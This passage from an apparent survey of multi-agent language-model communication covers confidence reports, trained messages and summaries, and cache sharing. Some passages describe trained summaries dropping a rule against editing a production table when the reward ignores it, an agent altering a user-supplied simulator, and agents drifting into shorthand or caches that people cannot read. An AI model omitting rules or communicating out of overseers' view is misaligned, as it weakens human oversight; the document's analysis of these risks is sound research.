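The last two rows of the table show that the receivers relied on the reported confidence. They also searched more and revised more answers when it was low. Hiding it lowered the score by nine points in the handoff set-up but by about one in mathematics, where the reviewer could check the whole solution. The nine-point drop probably overstates the value of a confidence report in general, because these receivers had learned to expect one. The comparison with the team that never had one is fairer and shows a gain of 11.5 points.

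An unreliable confidence report can make a team less accurate than having no report. When Fan and colleagues left out the direct penalty while training the receiver, accuracy with two reports fell to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of the team that passed no confidence. Having the agents write the probability as ordinary text also worked less well. In the logic problems, the first agent's written probability had an AUROC of 0.50, so it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

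They also tested the trained agents on longer chains of questions, with two or three handoffs instead of one. With three handoffs, accuracy was 20.2%, compared with 17.2% for the team without confidence, and the Brier scores were 0.17 and 0.67 respectively. Always reporting 20% confidence would have scored slightly better, at 0.16. The reported confidence was still useful for ranking answers by how likely they were to be right, with an AUROC of 0.76. All the agents ran on the same model, and every question had a definite right answer, whereas the investigator's diagnosis may not have one until long after the handoff.

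### What the receiver can do with each form

| Form of report | In the billing example | What the coder can do with it | Evidence that receivers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "70%" | Decide whether a check is worth its cost | Good for receivers trained to use it |
| Verbal hedge | "Probably the retry code, but two charges don't fit" | See what is in doubt, if the hedge names it | A written description showed more doubt than a score, but nobody had to act on it |
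| List of live alternatives | "Retry code 70%, some other cause 30%" | Change its mind when new evidence arrives | Good for LProp's trained component, which doesn't read a written list |
| Pointer to evidence | "See this search of the log" | Check the claim, or combine it with other evidence | Mixed |

The evidence on pointers is mixed because a receiver has to follow them. Chu and Shen's models made better decisions from the facts than from probabilities, but they were given the facts directly. In Salle and colleagues' study, telling agents where to find their full history did not improve their results. None of these experiments tested all four forms on the same receivers, so they can't show which works best.

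The forms also help with different decisions. Although "probably" is vague, the coder can use the clause about two charges to decide where to look. The 70% figure doesn't help with that, but it is more useful when the coder has to choose between running another test and going ahead. Even an accurate number isn't enough to make that choice, because it also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as does the choice to ask a question. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person.

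## Training agents to communicate better

Developers can also let agents learn from results which messages work. Earlier sections described training agents to ask questions and to report their confidence, and the same approach can shape every message a team sends. The aim is to choose how each agent writes and reads messages so as to maximize

expected task score − λ × expected number of tokens

where λ is the price of a token. If success counts as 1 and λ is 0.0002, an extra 500 tokens are worth sending only if they raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

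The hard part is credit assignment, or working out which messages helped or hurt the result. In the billing example, the only score may come after the reviewer has finished, many messages after the investigator's note. If the repair fails, the note may have been poor, or the coder may have ignored a good one. The simplest method applies the final score to every message in the run, so training discourages a good note if the run failed. These mistakes tend to average out, but only over many runs.

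Changing how one agent communicates may also bring no benefit until the other agent changes too. In *From Agents to Edges*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that sees the values 10 and 10 and correctly reports a mean of 10. A second agent holds the value 100 and has to find the mean of all three. If it averages 10 and 100, it gets 55 instead of 40. Including the number of values in the message helps only if the second agent uses that number.

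Researchers worked on this problem long before agents wrote in sentences. In 2016, Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained small neural networks to cooperate by exchanging signals with no preset meaning. In one of their methods, the signals were continuous numbers during training, so training could use the receiver's error to adjust what the sender sent. TarMAC, from 2019, also let agents learn whom to address. Language models pick words from a fixed list, so a receiver's error can't be passed back through a written message in the same way. Most newer methods learn from scores instead.

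### Optima

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optima*, trained a single model, Llama 3 8B, to play both agents in a conversation. In some tasks each agent had part of the documents needed to answer a question, and in others one agent solved a problem and the other criticized the solution. The basic version repeats four steps:

1. **Generate.** The agents hold several conversations about each question. For most tasks, the first round uses prompts that ask for different formats, such as a list or JSON, because the conversations would otherwise be too alike.
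2. **Rank.** Software scores each conversation with the reward below.
3. **Select.** It takes the best conversation for each question, discards those under a fixed threshold, and keeps the top 70% of the rest.
4. **Train.** The model learns to imitate these conversations without the format prompts, and the new model generates the next round.

The reward for a conversation is

R = task score − λ₁ × (tokens / tokens in the longest conversation on that question) + λ₂ / L

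L measures how improbable the least natural message in the conversation is under the original model, so the last term favors ordinary language. Chen and colleagues included this term because agents in earlier reinforcement learning research often developed communication that people couldn't understand.

A second version deals with credit more directly. It continues conversations from several different points, which produces 24 conversations per question, and values each message by the average reward of the conversations that follow it. The model then learns to prefer the better of two messages that continue the same conversation. Alternating between the two versions usually gave the best scores:

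| Task | Untrained debate | Alternating training |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (documents split) | 25.9, 544 tokens | 74.2, 55 tokens |
| HotpotQA (documents split) | 28.4, 571 tokens | 55.6, 63 tokens |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 71.4, 478 tokens | 77.1, 88 tokens |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.5, 515 tokens | 80.4, 247 tokens |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 29.8, 1,518 tokens | 29.3, 488 tokens |

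The first two scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the others are accuracy. On MATH, sampling eight answers from one untrained agent and taking the most common one scored higher than either, at 35.7%, but used 2,601 tokens.

Better communication probably explains only part of the gains. Training also teaches the model to answer this kind of question in the expected style, and the comparison doesn't include a single agent trained on the same questions. The token savings are easier to attribute to the penalty on tokens, because removing it made conversations on 2WikiMultiHopQA four to five times as long. Removing it also lowered F1 by 10.7 points for the alternating version but raised it by 6.8 for the version that only learned preferences, so penalizing tokens can reduce accuracy.

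Later methods have changed both what agents learn and how they get credit. *Agent-GSPO* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to balance task success against token use, and its agents learned to stay silent when a message wasn't worth the tokens. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) applies the older multi-agent methods to language models by training agents to choose whom to communicate with. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it used 112,000 tokens, compared with 97,000 for a single-agent system and between 471,000 and 2.71 million for other multi-agent methods.

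### Using later messages to judge earlier ones

A later message often explains what was wrong with an earlier one, and a single final score throws that explanation away. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation*, use it to give credit to individual tokens. An outside model extracts facts from the next few messages, such as the correction that 13 × 163 is 2,119 and not 2,123. The agent's own model then rates the earlier message twice, with and without these facts in view. The credit for each token is

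log(probability with the facts) − log(probability without them)

If the correction lowers a token's probability from 50% to 5%, the token's credit is about −2.3, and training makes the agent less likely to write that token in the same situation. This credit supplements the credit based on the final result and counts for less as training goes on. Once trained, the agents work without the outside model.

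On six sets of mathematics problems, a team of two roles running on Qwen3-4B averaged 64.3% on the first attempt, compared with 55.5% for the same team trained only on final results. The improvement depended on which facts were used as feedback. On three of the sets, the team trained only on final results scored 49.6%. Its score fell to 33.2% when the raw later messages were added as feedback, and to 42.6% when unfiltered facts were added. It rose to 64.9% only when software kept the facts that were associated with successful runs and that pushed the tokens in the direction the final result supported.

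Without its filters, the method therefore made performance worse, since later messages contain mistakes too. Two of those three sets have only 30 problems each. All the agents also saw the same problem, so the experiment doesn't show that they would get better at passing on private facts. Neither this study nor *Agent-GSPO* compares its method with Optima, so it's unclear how much the field has improved on Optima.

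### Training the summary writer

An agent that summarizes its own work can learn from whether it later succeeds. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its coding model Composer this way. The model gets space to think before it writes each compaction summary, then continues from the summary and a few other details, such as its plan and remaining tasks. One training run can include several summaries.

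Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every token the model writes in this chain gets the same final reward, including the summaries. The reward depends on whether the code is correct, succinct and well engineered. It also includes a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in a run, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 2, for example, the penalty is x/(1 + x). The first unit of effort adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds less than 0.01, so the model has a strong incentive to finish easy tasks quickly but little incentive to cut a hard one short.

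Cassano and Rush compared the trained summaries with those from a carefully tuned prompt on difficult coding tasks:

| | Tuned prompt | Trained summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the request for a summary | Thousands of tokens, nearly a dozen sections | Little more than "Please summarize the conversation" |
| Average length of the summary | More than 5,000 tokens | About 1,000 tokens |

The trained summaries halved the error caused by compaction, whether the model compacted at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. Both the model and the benchmark are Cursor's own. Composer had also been trained to work from its own short summaries, which may have put the tuned prompt at a disadvantage.

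Training encourages an agent to keep information in its summaries only if leaving it out can lower the reward. Suppose an agent is fixing billing software that charges customers twice, and it has been told not to edit the production table. If the tests check only for double charges, a summary that omits the ban gets the same reward as one that includes it. If the reward also penalizes length, omitting the ban could even score slightly higher. Developers who want trained summaries to keep such rules have to include tasks in which the agent loses its reward for breaking them.

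The summaries have stayed readable in at least one hard case. An early version of Composer took 170 turns to adapt the video game Doom to run on a simulated processor. One summary reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000, with headings for the goal, the work done, the errors fixed and what was still broken. A reviewer would also want to know that the agent had changed the simulator the user supplied for running the game, and the summary listed those changes.

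Salle and colleagues list several related systems that differ mainly in what they train. ReSum trains a separate summarizer and teaches the agent to reason from its summaries. MemAgent learns to maintain a fixed-length memory while reading a long text. In Context-Folding, an agent branches off to do part of a task and then replaces those steps with a summary. AgentFold learns to condense its context as it goes. In *Reasoning Cache*, a model similarly alternates between reasoning and summarizing so that it can keep improving at reasoning lengths far beyond those used in training.

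### Optimizing the instructions at both ends

Developers who can't retrain a model can still optimize its instructions. Lin and colleagues' method, PACO, treats each handoff as a unit made up of the sender's instructions, the receiver's instructions and the conventions the two agents share. A language model reads records of test runs and proposes changes to all three. PACO tests the changes on a few questions, then tests the promising ones on more, and keeps those that improve the final answer. It concentrates on the handoffs where earlier changes helped most, but still tries the others.

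The test used a chain of four agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Only the first two had documents, and the only message each later agent saw was from the agent before it. The table shows results on 800 HotpotQA questions. A high joint F1 requires both the right answer and the right supporting facts. PACT is a message format from *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) that needs no training, and GEPA is an earlier method for optimizing prompts.

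| Method | Joint F1 | Tokens used, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Simple starting instructions | 30.0 | |
| An extra model rewrites each message for the task | 24.4 | +120% |
| PACT | 46.4 | +5% |
| GEPA | 59.3 | +34% |
| PACO | 61.3 | +33% |

GEPA scores nearly as high as PACO, so most of the gain over the starting instructions evidently comes from prompt optimization in general. In smaller runs, PACO scored 49.4 when it changed the sender's and receiver's instructions together, 47.3 when it changed only the sender's and 46.2 when it changed only the receiver's. Repeated runs of PACO differed by up to 1.5 points, so these differences are modest. Without further changes, the optimized instructions also raised answer F1 on two other question sets, from 42.3 to 55.0 on DROP and from 29.6 to 45.1 on MuSiQue.

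In one case, two agents had to work out where a basketball player had been traded. Without PACO, the first agent passed on a correct sentence about two players changing teams, but the second agent read the trade backwards. With PACO, the first agent wrote each player's name with an arrow to his new team, and the second agent got it right.

The optimized messages use about 1,600 more tokens per question because PACO's objective leaves out the price of tokens. The search used another 24 million tokens. *AgentGrad* (2026) reports that its search averaged 23 million tokens per benchmark, compared with 32 million for GEPA in the same tests. With either method, the developer needs tasks with known answers and has to run the whole team of agents on them many times. A billing team could use old faults whose causes engineers have confirmed.

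### Sending internal states

In some systems, an agent sends another agent its key-value cache instead of a written message. This cache is a set of numbers that a language model stores for every token at every layer as it reads, and uses to choose each new word. In LatentMAS, which *KVMARK* (2026) describes, both agents run on the same model, and the receiver continues as if it had produced the sender's cache itself. This requires no extra training, but like a fork that copies the whole conversation, it fills the receiver's context with everything the sender has read.

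Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connect different models. Both models read the same question, and a small trained network translates the sender's cache and adds the result to the receiver's:

new cache = receiver's cache + translation(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

A switch at each layer controls whether anything is added there. Fu and colleagues train only the network, leaving both models unchanged, so that the receiver predicts good answers from the combined cache. They report that accuracy is about 3% to 5% higher than when the sender writes an analysis of the question, and that answers are 2.5 times as fast on average. In one pairing of very small models, the time per question fell from 1,596 to 445 milliseconds. Writing the sender's message had taken 1,312 milliseconds of the original time, so nearly all of the reduction came from skipping that step.

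These accuracy gains don't show that the cache carried a useful message. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave the receiver the cache from a different question. This swap made little difference on standard mathematics, science and medical questions, which the receiver could answer alone. In the seven tests with Qwen3 models, they ruled out an effect as large as the 2.8% average gain that LatentMAS reports over text. On the medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, while swapping it lowered accuracy by only 0.4. The receiver's accuracy therefore depended on having a normal cache, but depended little on whether that cache came from the same question.

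They then used made-up facts that only the sender had seen, with four possible answers to each question. The receiver was Qwen3-8B in each case.

| System | What it passes on | Correct with the right cache | Correct with another question's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | The whole cache | 100% | 11% |
| KVComm | The cache from about 30% of the layers | 32% | 23% |
| Cache-to-Cache | A translated cache | 23% | 23% |

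LatentMAS clearly can carry information that the receiver lacks. Its score with the wrong cache is below the 25% expected from guessing because the receiver used the wrong facts. The released version of Cache-to-Cache showed no sign of passing the facts on, but this test may be unfair to it because Fu and colleagues designed it for two models that read the same text. When Cheng and colleagues put the facts into the receiver's prompt as text, it answered almost every question correctly in all three set-ups. This shows how high a written handoff could score, but not that text would beat a cache in real work, because nobody had to write a message.

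Compatibility limits where agents can use these methods. LatentMAS needs both agents to run the same model, and Cheng and colleagues couldn't get it to work with Llama-3.2-3B. Cache-to-Cache needs a trained network for each pair of models. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) avoids training by taking a weighted average of two models' caches. It works across models of different sizes, but only if their caches have the same shape.

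Agents from different companies usually can't exchange caches or the internal data that LProp passes on, and people can't read either one. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark that would show whether anyone had altered a cache on its way to the receiver, but an unaltered cache can still contain a wrong diagnosis. Developers could also have the sender write a note for people to read, but this would lose most of the gain in speed, and the note might not match the cache.

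### Private codes and unfamiliar readers

Text can also become hard to follow if training rewards only success and brevity. Chen and colleagues give an example from a version of Optima trained without the reward term for ordinary language. Two agents had to decide which of two films came out later, and each knew one release date. The first wrote only "1968" and a final answer, before it had seen the other date. The second wrote "2011" and agreed. With the term included, each agent gave its film's title and year before either answered. In another example, the shorter messages left out so much of the reasoning that the second agent accepted a wrong answer. It corrected the answer when the first agent wrote out its steps.

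These messages are more like careless shorthand than a secret language. They were also 3 to 8 points less accurate on 2WikiMultiHopQA, depending on the version, but readability and accuracy may not go together in stronger models. Chu and Shen's compact version of the error-code manual worked because both agents knew the order of the rows, but anyone else would have seen a meaningless string. The researchers designed that code themselves, but agents trained with a large enough penalty per token might learn a similar one.

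Optima's reward term for ordinary language gives only partial protection, since it measures how likely the original model would be to write a message, and a false or incomplete message can score well. For example, "The double charges come from the retry code" is natural English even if the retry code isn't the cause. Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether people could follow the trained conversations.

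It is also unclear whether messages tuned to one receiver work for another. Optima's agents are copies of the same model, and PACO's tests used a single model family. Both papers tested transfer to new questions but kept the same receivers. Results from summaries written without such training give some reason for caution. When Salle and colleagues had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries, or removed the agent's reasoning before the summary, some models lost up to 20 points on PaperBench and others lost none.

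A developer could fairly easily check whether others can understand the trained messages by giving a sample to a different model and to a person, and asking each what to do next. If only the original receiver can answer, the team of agents will have trouble when the developer upgrades one of its models or an engineer has to take over.
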